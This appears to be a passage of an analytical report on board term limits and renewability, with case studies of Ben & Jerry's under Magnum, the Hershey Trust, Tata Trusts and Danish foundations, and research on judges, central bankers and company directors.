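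A shortage of candidates is a weaker reason for rich foundations to forgo term limits. In C3's survey, 60% of foundations paid their board members, as did 71% of those with more than $3 billion in assets. Pay should make replacements easier to find, but it also gives members a financial reason to stay. The argument that volunteers will leave when they are no longer useful therefore applies less to paid members.

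Charities also fear that donors who leave the board will stop giving. BoardSource suggests offering departing members emeritus status, an honorary title without a vote, or a place on an advisory council, a task force or a fundraising campaign. They could also return to the board after a year. These options should satisfy donors who give because they care about the work, but they won't satisfy those who give to have a say. A charity that depends on donors who want a say may have trouble overruling them while they are on the board. BoardSource also expects rotation to bring in more supporters, because former members remain attached to the organisation. None of the surveys compares what members give before and after they leave, so a charity has to judge the effect on giving from its own records.

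Critics of term limits in legislatures and companies often object that departing members take knowledge with them. On volunteer boards, members meet only a few times a year and often come from other fields, so they may need most of a first term to understand what the organisation does. BoardSource's 2017 edition found that boards that knew their organisation's programmes well also did better at strategy, engagement and fundraising. If that knowledge comes mainly from years of service, a six-year limit loses much of it. BoardSource instead recommends ongoing education, which can reach new members as easily as old ones, and exit interviews with members who leave. These interviews are most useful if the board asks about unfinished business and doubts the member never raised, and keeps the answers where future members will find them.

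### Whether limits improve results

The 2017 survey's findings about good boards concern practices other than term limits, so they do not show whether limits help. For example, boards that regularly assessed their own performance received higher grades, but a board can do this with or without term limits. Chief executives and board chairs gave the grades, and their judgement depends on their role. 76% of chairs agreed that board members took collective responsibility for failures, but only 55% of chief executives did. BoardSource states that the survey has no objective measure of organisational effectiveness and cannot show cause and effect.

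Other evidence for limits comes mostly from professional experience. Altavilla says that boards are usually "reinvigorated and refreshed" when members reach their limits. His claim carries some weight because he has seen this from inside several organisations, but he doesn't compare them with similar boards that kept their members. People may also notice newcomers' energy sooner than they notice that nobody is asking a question a departed member would have remembered to ask.

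Form 990 has no question about term limits, which makes better research difficult. Charities use the form to report their finances and whether they discovered a significant diversion of assets, such as theft. Researchers can therefore use it to study whether charities with audits or conflict-of-interest policies have fewer such losses. To study term limits, they must first read bylaws or survey charities to learn which ones have them. A finding that well-governed charities lose less money would not show that term limits contributed, since careful boards may adopt term limits, audits and conflict-of-interest policies together.

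BoardSource now has some of the data needed to test directly whether limits help. In 2026 it asked respondents for their tax identification numbers and matched the charities to federal data on income and assets. But the sample of 468 is small. If 54% of those charities have limits, the test would compare about 253 charities with limits to 215 without. It would have at least a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if the difference were at least a quarter of a standard deviation. Huang and Hilary estimated a gain about a tenth of that size in the value of companies when average tenure rises from five years to seven. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 43,000 charities.

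Misuse of assets would be harder still to study because it is rare. If one charity in 200 discovered a serious case each year, a sample of 468 would contain two or three cases a year. A researcher would do better to start with charities that reported a loss, match each with several similar ones that did not, and collect the bylaws of both groups.

A charity may adopt a term limit after a scandal, which would make limits look harmful, or once it has grown enough to attract plenty of candidates, which would make them look beneficial. BoardSource's surveys don't follow the same organisations from one edition to the next, so they can't separate these effects of timing from the effect of the limit itself. A convincing study would track charities for several years before and after they adopted a limit, and would check whether the limit made anyone leave. On the board that Altavilla describes, two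 of the four members due to leave stayed on, but a survey would still have counted it as a board with a term limit.

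## What have term limits done on boards that guard a company's mission?

On boards that guard a company's mission, the effect of a term limit has depended more on who wrote it than on its length. At the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, a new parent company introduced a nine-year limit during a lawsuit by the independent directors, three of whom, out of six, had already served longer than that. The other three left during a dispute over a code of conduct, and no court has yet decided whether the limit was lawful. At the Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania, a similar limit came from a public official who thought the board needed new members. The trustees of India's Tata Trusts voted to let one another serve for life, but within about a year they had fallen out over what that promise meant.

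### How Ben & Jerry's got an independent board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and sold it to the consumer-goods company Unilever in 2000. The merger agreement was meant to keep the brand's activism alive under an owner that might not share its views. The former independent directors set out its main terms in a court brief, Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026):

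- The independent directors, called Class I directors, hold most of the seats and designate the candidates who will succeed them. The owner must then elect those candidates.
- They serve one-year terms, and the agreement sets no maximum number of terms.
- The owner may remove a Class I director only if a majority of that class asks for it in writing.
- The board has "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It can stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark.

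This self-perpetuating board rests on a contract with the owner. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, thought its permanence set the deal apart from other purchases of socially minded businesses. The former directors quote him as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

The agreement also defines an "Ineligible Director" and bars the owner from electing one. If the owner could add its own grounds for ineligibility, it could clear the board without formally removing anyone. The dispute twenty-five years later centred on that possibility.

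The arrangement worked well for many years. According to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026), the brand expanded from four countries to more than forty, and its revenue rose more than fivefold. The former directors credit the board with saving a Vermont factory from closure and resisting cheaper ingredients.

Relations broke down in 2021, after Ben & Jerry's announced it would end sales in the occupied West Bank. Unilever later arranged for an Israeli businessman to keep selling the ice cream there. The board voted 5–2 to sue, with the two Unilever appointees opposed, as Fortune (2022) reported. The two sides settled that December, but the independent directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza, and later of blocking criticism of Donald Trump and forcing out a chief executive who had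 worked with them. Unilever denied censoring the brand and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

Greenfield left in September 2025. In a statement quoted by Chapman (2025), he wrote that the independence on which the founders had based the sale was "gone".

### The nine-year limit

Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company (TMICC) on 6 December 2025. Nine days later, Ben & Jerry's (2025) announced a nine-year term limit for its board, "in line with the TMICC Group governance model and best practices". Directors who had already served longer could not stand for re-election in 2026.

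This ruled out three people: Jennifer Henderson, Daryn Dodson and the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008. Accounts of Mittal's departure differ. Marrow (2026) reported that Magnum had deemed her unfit to serve, a separate ground from length of service. The former directors say Magnum removed her immediately and gave the other two until the end of the year.

Ben & Jerry's nine-year limit took effect almost at once because it counted past service. If it had counted only service from December 2025 onward, it would have removed nobody until December 2034. India's Companies Act disregarded long-serving directors' past service in this way in 2014. South Korea counted past service but let many directors finish their terms. The three affected directors at Ben & Jerry's had one-year terms, so they had little time left to serve.

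Nine-year thresholds are common in corporate governance, but they often have milder consequences than removal. The British code, for example, doesn't force directors out after nine years. The former directors point out that Unilever, a British company, never suggested in 25 years that any such rule applied to a board in Vermont.

The limit alone would not have given Magnum control. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) counted eight directors before the departures, two of them linked to the parent company and Unilever. (The Straits Times put the total at nine.) Without the three who were over the limit, independent directors would still have held three of the remaining five seats. Under the merger agreement, they could then have designated three successors, who might have been just as willing to sue.

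As a second requirement, Ben & Jerry's asked every director to reaffirm compliance with Magnum's Code of Business Integrity, and described the request as consistent with the merger agreement. The former directors allege that the new code would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and social media devices. All six had left the board by 23 January 2026.

Magnum also turned away Chris Miller, whom the independent directors had nominated to join the board. Miller had worked at Ben & Jerry's for seventeen years and had led its social mission. By the independent directors' account, Magnum's chief executive welcomed the appointment as "excellent news", then reversed course within days and cited bylaws that the company had amended after the appointment. The former directors also say that most of the directors Magnum removed had served less than nine years. That was true of only three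 of the six, so they may be counting Miller as a seventh.

### Good governance or a way to silence critics

Magnum's case is partly about good governance and partly about Mittal's conduct. Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Jochanan Senf, said the changes would strengthen governance, increase transparency and commit the company to greater accountability. In counterclaims filed on 4 September 2026, Magnum accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Magnum also alleges that she appointed friends to the board over independent candidates, and that she channelled about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, to the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit she had founded.

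If those allegations are true, this is a case of entrenchment. The chair of a self-perpetuating board fills it with friends, and nobody outside can correct this because only those friends can ask for the chair's removal. A parent company in that position might reasonably see a term limit as the only remedy left.

Mittal disputes the allegations and has sued Unilever for defamation. Her lawyers say that Unilever executives once called the same accusations "extreme personal slander". Unilever and Magnum want the court to dismiss her suit.

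The former directors think Magnum used the limit to get rid of critics. They allege that Peter ter Kulve, who then ran Unilever's ice-cream division and now runs Magnum, told the previous chief executive of Ben & Jerry's in February 2024, "You need to fix your board." He allegedly added that he would otherwise get rid of the directors or fire the chief executive. They also allege that Unilever's general counsel offered Mittal a prominent post at a Unilever-funded nonprofit if she resigned and the directors dropped their lawsuit. These claims come from one side's pleadings, and no court has tested them.

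Cohen objects more broadly that Magnum is destroying the structure that made the brand successful, and he has campaigned for the brand's sale to owners who share its founding mission. Whitney Nguyen of NorthStar, an investor quoted by Fortune (2026), made a commercial version of the argument, saying that the social mission is the brand's equity and that Magnum had dismantled it.

The timing fits both accounts, since a newly listed company has reason to align its subsidiaries' rules with its own and an owner facing a lawsuit has reason to want the plaintiffs gone. The design of the limit is better evidence of motive. A company that only wanted regular turnover could have staggered the departures and let the remaining independent directors choose the successors. Magnum instead applied the limit to past service and rejected the directors' own nominee. If the problem was Mittal's conduct, the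 limit was broader than necessary, because it also ended the service of two colleagues who are not accused of misconduct in the reported counterclaims.

### A term limit as a condition for money

Magnum also sought term limits at the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity whose rules the company could not rewrite. A 2025 audit had found what Ben & Jerry's called "material deficiencies" in the foundation's financial controls and governance, including conflicts of interest. The company offered to keep funding the foundation if it adopted a code of ethics, a conflict-of-interest policy, stronger financial controls and term limits for trustees. The former directors say that the audit found no wrongdoing and that the conditions also restricted trustees' criticism of Magnum.

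The trustees refused. Alfred (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says it will shut down*, reported that the company cut off funding and evicted the foundation's three employees in July 2026, and that the foundation said it would close at the end of the year. By the company's figures, Unilever had provided more than $70 million for the foundation's grants since 2000. Magnum calls the foundation's account a "mischaracterization", according to Brady (2026) in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's*.

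Most of these conditions are ordinary. Many American nonprofits have term limits, and a charity that funds a trustee's organisation needs a strict conflict-of-interest policy. But a funder that sets the trustees' terms gains some power over who the trustees are, even when each condition is sensible. The foundation had not written a term limit of its own to offer instead.

### What the court has decided

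On 21 August 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. His decision was mainly about who had the right to sue, and he did not rule on whether the nine-year limit was valid.

The independent directors had sued partly on behalf of Ben & Jerry's itself, but the judge held that the merger agreement gave them no right to do so, including in disputes over appointing and removing directors. He found the board's powers "limited and outlined exhaustively" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). He acknowledged that this was "in tension" with the clauses that give the board authority over parts of the business.

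The agreement had a serious weakness. It let the directors protect the mission but did not let them sue in the company's name when the owner overrode them. The company could not be expected to sue either, because its owner controls it.

According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), the directors can still challenge the new eligibility requirements and sue on their own behalf over payments that Unilever allegedly missed under the 2022 settlement. Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant. In a statement quoted in *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit* (Mishra, 2026), Magnum welcomed the decision but noted that the judge had considered only whether the remaining claims had a legal basis and had not decided them "on their merits".

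The former directors argue that disqualifying a director amounts to removing one, but the question is still open. Under the agreement, the owner "shall not otherwise remove" a director without the written request, and the former directors see no exception for new eligibility rules. They cite an 1879 New York decision that a company cannot use its bylaws to take away a right it has already granted by contract.

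According to the former directors' brief, the defendants reply that they amended the bylaws properly, that the amendments codified existing requirements, and that the directors had waived their right to object. The former directors answer that the defendants described the requirements as "new" in their filing, and that nobody could have waived in 2022 an objection to a limit that did not exist until 2025.

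One-year terms probably help Magnum. Directors must be re-elected to stay on after their terms end, so the company can argue that it removed nobody and only declined to re-elect people who no longer qualified. The former directors' best response is that the agreement lets them, not the owner, designate the candidates. If the court accepts Magnum's reading, the ban on removal protects a director for at most a year at a time.

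### The new directors

Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors on 26 August 2026, five days after the ruling. The board had had no independent directors for seven months. The new directors are Nora Benavidez, a civil-rights lawyer; Michael McAfee, who runs PolicyLink, an institute that works on economic and social equity; and Eva Schulte, who runs an environmental charity. ESG Dive lists Senf and Michiel Kruyt as the other two members.

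The company found the three directors through a recruitment agency, according to ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry’s appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance*. Cohen argues that the company added them improperly. A spokesperson told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch*, that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's "the right governance as per the merger agreement". Under that agreement, the sitting independent directors choose the candidates, but by then there were no sitting independent directors left.

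The newcomers' careers suggest that they care about the mission, and they may prove stubborn. Benavidez said when she was appointed that freedom means something only if people defend it when speaking out has consequences. But all three joined after Senf became chief executive in 2025, so every independent director is now co-opted by the measure Coles and colleagues used for listed companies. Independent directors also hold a smaller majority, with three of five seats instead of six of eight.

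The board has also lost nearly all its independent institutional memory. None of the three was on it when the company and Unilever negotiated the 2022 settlement. To learn what Unilever promised, they will have to rely on documents, management or their predecessors, who are in court against the company. Cohen, who remembers the original bargain better than almost anyone, has breakfast with Senf every six to eight weeks but has no formal role.

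It is too early to say what the change has done to the mission. Magnum said in June 2026 that the brand had recently spoken out on immigration enforcement, Iran and freedom of speech, while the board had no independent directors, so the activism did not stop when the directors left. Sales also grew by more than 9% in the third quarter. However, an independent board matters most when the owner wants silence, and statements that the owner was happy to approve are weak evidence of whether the brand can still speak out then. Cohen says that Magnum still forbids criticism of Trump.

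### A limit from a public authority: the Hershey Trust

At Ben & Jerry's the limit came from the party the board was supposed to restrain, while at the Hershey Trust Company in Pennsylvania it came from a regulator. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left his fortune to a trust for a school for children from poor families. The Hershey Trust Company manages that trust and in 2016 controlled about 80% of the votes at the chocolate company. Its directors guard the school's interests first, and their power over the chocolate company serves that end.

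The state's attorney general supervises charitable trusts on the public's behalf. In 2016 the office was in a dispute with the trust's board over directors' pay, conflicts of interest and how long directors had served. Newspapers reported that the settlement that July limited directors to ten years, and that directors who had already served longer agreed to leave. The board continued to choose its own members.

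Like Magnum's limit, this one counted past service and removed sitting guardians. Unlike Magnum, the attorney general had no share in the company's profits and did not pick the replacements. The board also agreed to the terms, though under pressure.

It is better for a regulator to set a board's term limits than for the company the board oversees to do so, but a regulator can have interests of its own. When the trust tried to sell the chocolate company in 2002, Attorney General Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, which was unpopular in the town of Hershey. The 2016 settlement came weeks after the chocolate company rejected a takeover bid from its rival Mondelez, so a change of trustees could also have affected who would own the company.

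### Life tenure at Tata Trusts

The Tata Trusts, a group of Indian charities, together own about two thirds of Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata business group. Their long-time chairman, Ratan Tata, died in October 2024. That month the trustees of the two largest trusts resolved to reappoint one another with no time limit as their fixed terms ended.

The promise soon failed for Mehli Mistry, a trustee since 2022. When his term ended in October 2025, three of his colleagues voted against renewing it. His supporters held that the resolution had made renewal a formality, but the three evidently thought they were still free to choose. Mistry left in early November instead of continuing to contest the decision.

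The state of Maharashtra had meanwhile changed its law on public trusts to limit trustees with life tenure to a quarter of a board's seats. Another trustee, Venu Srinivasan, had just received a life appointment, and in November the trust replaced it with a three-year term.

The dispute shows that a self-perpetuating board's tenure rules bind it only as long as its members want to keep them. The nonprofit board that Altavilla describes relaxed a term limit by passing a resolution, and the Tata trustees went back on a promise of life tenure by voting no. Life tenure also gave dissenters limited protection. A trustee who already has it is safe, but colleagues decide who gets it, so a faction can remove an opponent at the last renewal before the life term begins.

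### Danish foundations

Denmark has far more experience with this kind of ownership. Foundations control several of its largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Denmark's Committee on Foundation Governance publishes *Recommendations on Foundation Governance*, and foundations must follow the recommendations or explain why they do not. The recommendations include terms of two to four years and an age limit, but no cap on total service. A member who has served more than twelve years no longer counts as independent but can stay on the board.

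The Danish approach therefore resembles the British code more than Magnum's limit. A foundation can keep a veteran who knows the company's history, provided that enough of the other members are independent. Nobody can use the rule to clear the board, because a member who passes twelve years no longer counts as independent but can stay.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark replaced their managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. This suggests that stability can suit a long-term purpose, and that a mission-controlling owner may not need fast turnover to stay effective.

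However, this is weak evidence about term limits on the foundations' own boards, because the turnover was among the companies' managers. Slow replacement of those managers could reflect either patience or leniency. Founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation when it is already strong, which would lengthen survival whatever the foundation did. A company can also last for a century while drifting from its founder's purpose.

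### Who wrote the rule and who filled the seats

The thresholds in these cases are similar, at nine, ten and twelve years, so length explains little of the difference in what happened.

| Board | Who wrote the rule | Effect on sitting members | Who chose successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | The parent company | Three over the limit had to leave | The company, though the former directors claim that right |
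| Hershey Trust | The attorney general and the board, by agreement | Those over the limit had to leave | The board |
| Tata Trusts | The trustees, then the state legislature | One lost his seat at renewal; one life term became three years | The trustees |
| Danish foundations | A national committee | Long-serving members lose independent status only | Whoever the foundation's charter names, often the board |

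Who chooses the successors probably matters most. When the Hershey directors left, colleagues with the same duty to the school chose their replacements. At Ben & Jerry's, the departures moved that choice from the guardians to the company they were guarding. A nine-year limit would have renewed the board under Hershey's arrangement, but even a fifteen-year limit could have ended the board's independence at Ben & Jerry's, where Mittal had served seventeen years.

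Founders who want to prevent this can write a term limit into the original agreement, before anyone knows whom it will remove. The Ben & Jerry's agreement had none, which left the owner able to argue that a sensible rule was missing. A ban on removing guardians is also too narrow if the owner can still change who is eligible, how many members make a quorum or what members must sign. The agreement would need to require the guardians' consent to change any of those rules, name someone outside the company to fill the seats if every guardian leaves, and give the guardians the right to enforce the agreement in court.

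## Does it matter more how long a term lasts or whether it can be renewed?

Whether a term is renewable probably matters more for a board member's independence than how long it lasts. Judges who need reappointment tend to favour whoever grants it, and this tendency weakens when they can't serve again. The length of a term also doesn't determine how long a member will stay, since one-year terms can be renewed for decades. But ruling out renewal removes one reason to work hard, and a member who can't serve again may start thinking about who will employ them next.

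### How short terms add up

Suppose a member serves one-year terms and wins each renewal with the same probability *p*. The member is certain to serve the first year, serves a second with probability *p*, a third with probability *p*², and so on. Expected service is the sum of these chances:

1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*) years

If each term lasts *m* years and a director's chance of renewal at the end of each term is *p*, expected service is *m*/(1 − *p*) years. With one-year terms, a renewal rate of 80% gives five years and a rate of 95% gives twenty. A cap of *L* one-year terms reduces expected service to (1 − *p*^*L*)/(1 − *p*) years.

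| Chance of renewal each year | Expected service, no cap (years) | Expected service, nine-year cap (years) | Chance of staying past nine years, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 | Under 1% |
| 80% | 5 | 4.3 | 13% |
| 90% | 10 | 6.1 | 39% |
| 95% | 20 | 7.4 | 63% |
| 99% | 100 | 8.6 | 91% |

At a 99% renewal rate, members in effect stay until they die or choose to leave. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a board from one that renews 95% of the time. A five-member board would refuse a renewal about once in twenty years at the 99% rate and about once in four years at the 95% rate. The cap makes little difference on a board that often refuses renewals, but at a 95% rate it cuts expected service by almost two thirds.

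### The price of displeasing the renewer

A member who wants another term has reason to please whoever grants it. That reason is stronger the more expected service the member would lose by casting an unwelcome vote, which is the drop in the chance of renewal multiplied by the years of service renewal would bring. Suppose one such vote lowers the next chance of renewal from 95% to 80%. Without a cap, renewal brings twenty more years on average, so the member loses 0.15 × 20, or three years of expected service. Under a nine-year cap, the member loses about one year by casting the same vote in the first year, just over half a year in the fifth and nothing in the ninth.

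Smart and Sturm apply similar reasoning to politicians in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*. In their model, a term limit makes holding office less valuable, so politicians act more openly on their own preferences. Voters can then identify politicians who disagree with them and vote those politicians out. A two-term limit can therefore leave voters better off. A single-term limit would not bring the same benefit, because voters could not act on what they learned.

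Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, studied independent directors of Chinese companies, who can serve two terms, usually of three years each. In their sample, 44.6% of directors who dissented were reappointed, compared with 55.6% of those who did not. If dissent caused that gap, it shortened a first-term director's expected service by 0.11 × 3 years, or about four months.

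Even this modest penalty seems to have affected how directors voted. When independent directors split over a proposal, those in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues on the same proposal. Experience doesn't seem to explain the difference, because years spent as a director in the same industry had no significant effect. The result covers only the rare proposals that divided a board. In a wider sample, first-term directors did not dissent less, perhaps because managers kept their worst proposals away from boards ready to object.

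### Four ways to set terms

The next table compares four designs, using the same 95% and 80% chances of renewal.

| Design | Cost of one unwelcome vote | When others can replace a weak member | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year terms, no limit | Three years of expected service | Every year | Can build for decades |
| One-year terms, nine-year cap | One year at first, falling to nothing | Every year | Up to nine years |
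| One nine-year term | Nothing | After nine years, or sooner for misconduct | Up to nine years |
| Service for life | Nothing | Only for misconduct | Can build for decades |

A single non-renewable term and life service both protect members who vote independently, because nobody can punish them by denying renewal, but they also protect members who stop reading the board papers. Misconduct rules rarely cover laziness or poor judgement, so appointers have to choose well at the start. A bad choice does more harm under life service, which also gives appointers a reason to prefer young candidates. Members serving for life can also time their departure so that a sympathetic appointer chooses their successor.

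A cap with annual renewal lies between these designs, but it protects members only late in their service, when they have few renewals left to lose. New members have the most future service to lose, and they also know the least and depend most on others for information.

### Central banks

Central banks often have to raise interest rates against governments' wishes, so many countries give central bankers long terms. Under the European Union's treaties, each of the six members of the European Central Bank's executive board serves a single eight-year term that cannot be renewed. National governments choose the members jointly, but only the EU's Court of Justice can remove one, and only at the request of the bank's governing bodies. The first members received terms of four to eight years so that they would not all leave together.

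The heads of the national central banks, who vote on interest rates alongside the executive board, have weaker protection. The treaties require their terms to last at least five years and allow renewal. Comparing how the two groups vote would help test whether renewal matters, but the bank does not publish individual votes.

The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve serve fourteen-year terms. One term ends every two years, so a president who serves four years can normally fill two seats. A governor who completes a full term cannot be reappointed, but one who first finishes a predecessor's term can then serve a full one. Alan Greenspan stayed for eighteen and a half years this way. The chair holds that post for a separate, renewable four-year term, so the most influential governor also needs the president's approval again soonest.

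Most Federal Reserve governors leave long before their fourteen-year terms end, which gives presidents more appointments than the schedule suggests. How long members actually serve may matter more than the legal term. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found in 1992 that in developing countries, a central bank's legal independence had no clear link to inflation, but frequent replacement of its governor was associated with higher inflation. High inflation can also lead to a governor's dismissal, which may explain part of that association.

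### Judges who need reappointment

The European Court of Human Rights offers one of the clearest tests. Each member state has one judge there, who also sits on cases against that state. Until 2010, judges served six-year terms and needed their governments to nominate them again for another term. A treaty amendment then introduced single nine-year terms. Advokatbladet, a Norwegian legal magazine, contrasts these with the six-year renewable terms at the EU's Court of Justice. The reasoning for the change, according to a legal text in the database Lexploria, is that European practice generally favours appointing judges for life and, where their terms are limited, ruling out reappointment.

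The change applied at once to judges already on the court, so behaviour could change without new judges being appointed. Afterwards, judges favoured their own states less. Molbæk-Steensig found in *Judicial independence and impartiality* that judges on non-renewable terms also wrote more opinions criticising the states that had appointed them and fewer defending those states. The reform both lengthened terms and ended renewal, so these results cannot fully separate the two effects. The end of renewal is the more likely explanation, because renewal was the governments' main leverage over sitting judges.

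American state courts show a similar pattern. *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (Shepherd, 2009) examines more than 28,000 state supreme court cases from 1995 to 1998, decided by over 470 judges. Judges who needed a governor or legislature to reappoint them were more likely to vote for the government when it was a party to a case, and this tendency grew as reappointment approached. Where governors made the decision, the tendency disappeared among judges in their last term before mandatory retirement.

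The differences were small, and Shepherd could not rule out every lasting difference between states as the cause, since few states changed their systems in those four years. The timing is more persuasive, because judges who simply sympathised with the government would have no obvious reason to show more sympathy just before reappointment.

Comparing different judges may still exaggerate the effect. Kang and Shepherd's book *Free to Judge* made this comparison and found that campaign donations predicted elected judges' votes only a third to a half as strongly in a last term. *Free to Judge Revisited* (Kang and Shepherd, 2025) followed 31 justices from their second-to-last term into their last. Across almost 6,900 business cases, the link between business donations and votes for business was only about 15% weaker in the last term. When the business share of a justice's donations rose by one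 percentage point, the chance of a vote for the business rose by 0.53 points before the last term and 0.45 points during it.

The new result supports the claim that the prospect of re-election biases judges, but it also suggests that most of the link has another cause, probably that donors back candidates who already agree with them. The single long term that Kang and Shepherd recommend would not change who gets chosen. Re-election may not affect every kind of case. Harvey and Yntiso (2021), in *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals*, found that an approaching election had no additional effect on appeal judges' votes in criminal cases.

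### When renewal improves oversight

The hope of renewal can also make a director stricter with managers. In *Do Director Elections Matter?*, Fos describes a study with Li and Tsoutsoura of American company boards from 2001 to 2010. The closer directors were to their next election, the more strongly the chief executive's departure depended on the company's performance. A one-standard-deviation change in the time until election was associated with a 15% change in the strength of that link.

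The timing of a company's own elections might reflect something else about the company, so the researchers also used the dates when its directors faced election on other boards, and the result held. But it was absent at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that elections help less when the person the board oversees runs its meetings.

Directors at companies that replaced a chief executive were also more likely to keep their board seats, so being strict seems to have helped them stay. The judges in Shepherd's study faced the opposite incentive, because the government that could reappoint them was also a party to the cases. Renewable terms therefore seem to strengthen oversight when the people who decide on renewal want strong oversight, but weaken it when those people are the ones being overseen.

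Some of those who decide on renewals also reward good work. *Shaping the bench*, Hermansen and Naurin's study of reappointments at the EU's Court of Justice, found that governments considered a judge's influence on the court as well as ideology. Influential judges were more likely to keep their seats when the court assigned important roles openly and selectively. Secret voting did not protect judges whose ideology their governments disliked.

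Evidence on the length of renewable terms is less clear. Directors on a staggered company board usually serve three-year terms, with a third of them up for election each year, while directors on other company boards usually face election every year. Researchers long believed that staggered boards entrenched directors and reduced company value, but *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2016) reached the opposite conclusion using data from 1978 to 2015. So a board can't count on better oversight from shortening its renewable terms from three years to one.

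### Behaviour in a last term

A member who cannot serve again has nothing to gain from whoever decides on renewal, which weakens good incentives as well as bad ones. In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, Besley and Case (1995) tested this by comparing American state governors from 1950 to 1986 who could run again with those barred by a term limit. Taxes and spending changed when the limit applied and the governor was a Democrat, and state income fell.

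When Besley and Case repeated the analysis in 2003 with later data, the effect had faded. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) suggest in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* that this happened because many states had moved from one-term to two-term limits, so more of the governors in a last term had already won re-election once. These governors had less reason to work hard than those who could run again, but they had more experience, and voters had already removed some of the weakest.

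A simplified version of their model shows how these effects can offset each other. Suppose half of all candidates are competent. Competent governors always succeed if they work hard and 70% of the time if they don't. Incompetent governors never succeed. Voters re-elect only those who succeeded.

- **Single term.** The governor has no reason to work hard, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%.
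- **First of two terms.** The governor works hard to win re-election, which raises the chance to 50%.
- **Second and last term.** The governor stops working hard but must be competent to have won re-election, so the chance is 70%.

Alt and colleagues measured the two effects using data from 1950 to 2000 for fourteen states that had changed from one-term to two-term limits. They compared single-term governors with two other groups. First-term governors who could run again had different incentives from single-term governors, while governors in a second and last term had more experience and had already won re-election. Taxes and spending were 3% to 5% lower under both groups than under single-term governors. Economic growth was about 0.7 percentage points higher under first-term governors who could run again, but the gain under second-term governors was smaller and not statistically significant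 in the main comparison.

These findings count against a short single term, which provides neither the incentive of possible renewal nor a chance to reassess the member before a second term. They are weaker evidence against a single term of eight or fourteen years, in which a member can gain plenty of experience. The study also can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of removing weak governors, and it treats low taxes and spending as good performance, which some voters would dispute.

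Other research finds that politicians work less or behave worse at the end of their careers. Alt and colleagues cite studies in which retiring members of the US Congress voted less often, though the evidence on whether they voted differently is mixed. Brazilian mayors who could run again were less corrupt than those who could not. Fouirnaies and Hall found that state legislators also did less once they could not run for re-election.

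Directors in a last term may object more. Jiang and colleagues found this in China, but results differ between two versions of the South Korean study. *Outside Director Tenure Length* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2023) reports a significant rise in objections from second-term directors in 2021 relative to first-term ones, while the other version reports no significant difference. Only 89 of 79,610 votes went against management, so a few directors could change the result. Directors who object more in a last term could also put in less effort, since a last term frees them both to disagree and to stop preparing for meetings.

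### The next employer

Barring renewal does not remove every career incentive. Stiansen notes in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* that governments can still reward loyal judges with other posts. A board member may likewise hope for a job at the company the board oversees, and one trustee of Anthropic's trust later joined the company. Such a move does not prove that the member was lenient, but colleagues and outsiders can't easily tell whether the prospect of a job influenced earlier decisions.

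How the prospect of another position affects a director's oversight depends on who is hiring. Jiang and colleagues found that directors who dissented went on to receive more seats on other boards, so a director who wanted those seats had reason to be strict. A director who hopes for a job at the company they oversee has reason to be lenient.

The usual answer is a waiting period, which makes the job less valuable by delaying it. If there is a 30% chance each year that an offer disappears, it has a 49% chance of surviving a two-year wait. The wait also makes it harder for a company to reward a particular decision while people remember it. However, a company can still keep an informal promise after the wait ends. José Manuel Barroso joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 2016, twenty months after he stepped down as president of the European Commission. The waiting period was then eighteen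 months. The Commission later lengthened it to two years for commissioners and three for the president.

Waiting periods before taking a new job can also influence how long people stay. A Federal Reserve governor who leaves early cannot work for a bank in the Federal Reserve System for two years, but one who completes a full term can start at once. This discourages banks from luring governors away mid-term, but it doesn't stop a governor from spending the last year of a full term looking for a job at a bank.

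Under American audit law, an accounting firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. This rule puts the burden on the company. A mission-controlling board could use the same principle by having the company's charter forbid the company to hire or pay a former guardian for a set period, so that the board would not have to pursue a former colleague in court.

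### What carries over to part-time boards

The finding about reappointment should carry over best, because Jiang and colleagues observed it in part-time directors and others observed it in judges. The pressure of seeking reappointment may be weaker for a volunteer with a successful career elsewhere, who loses little by leaving, but it could be strong for a member who values the fees, prestige or influence.

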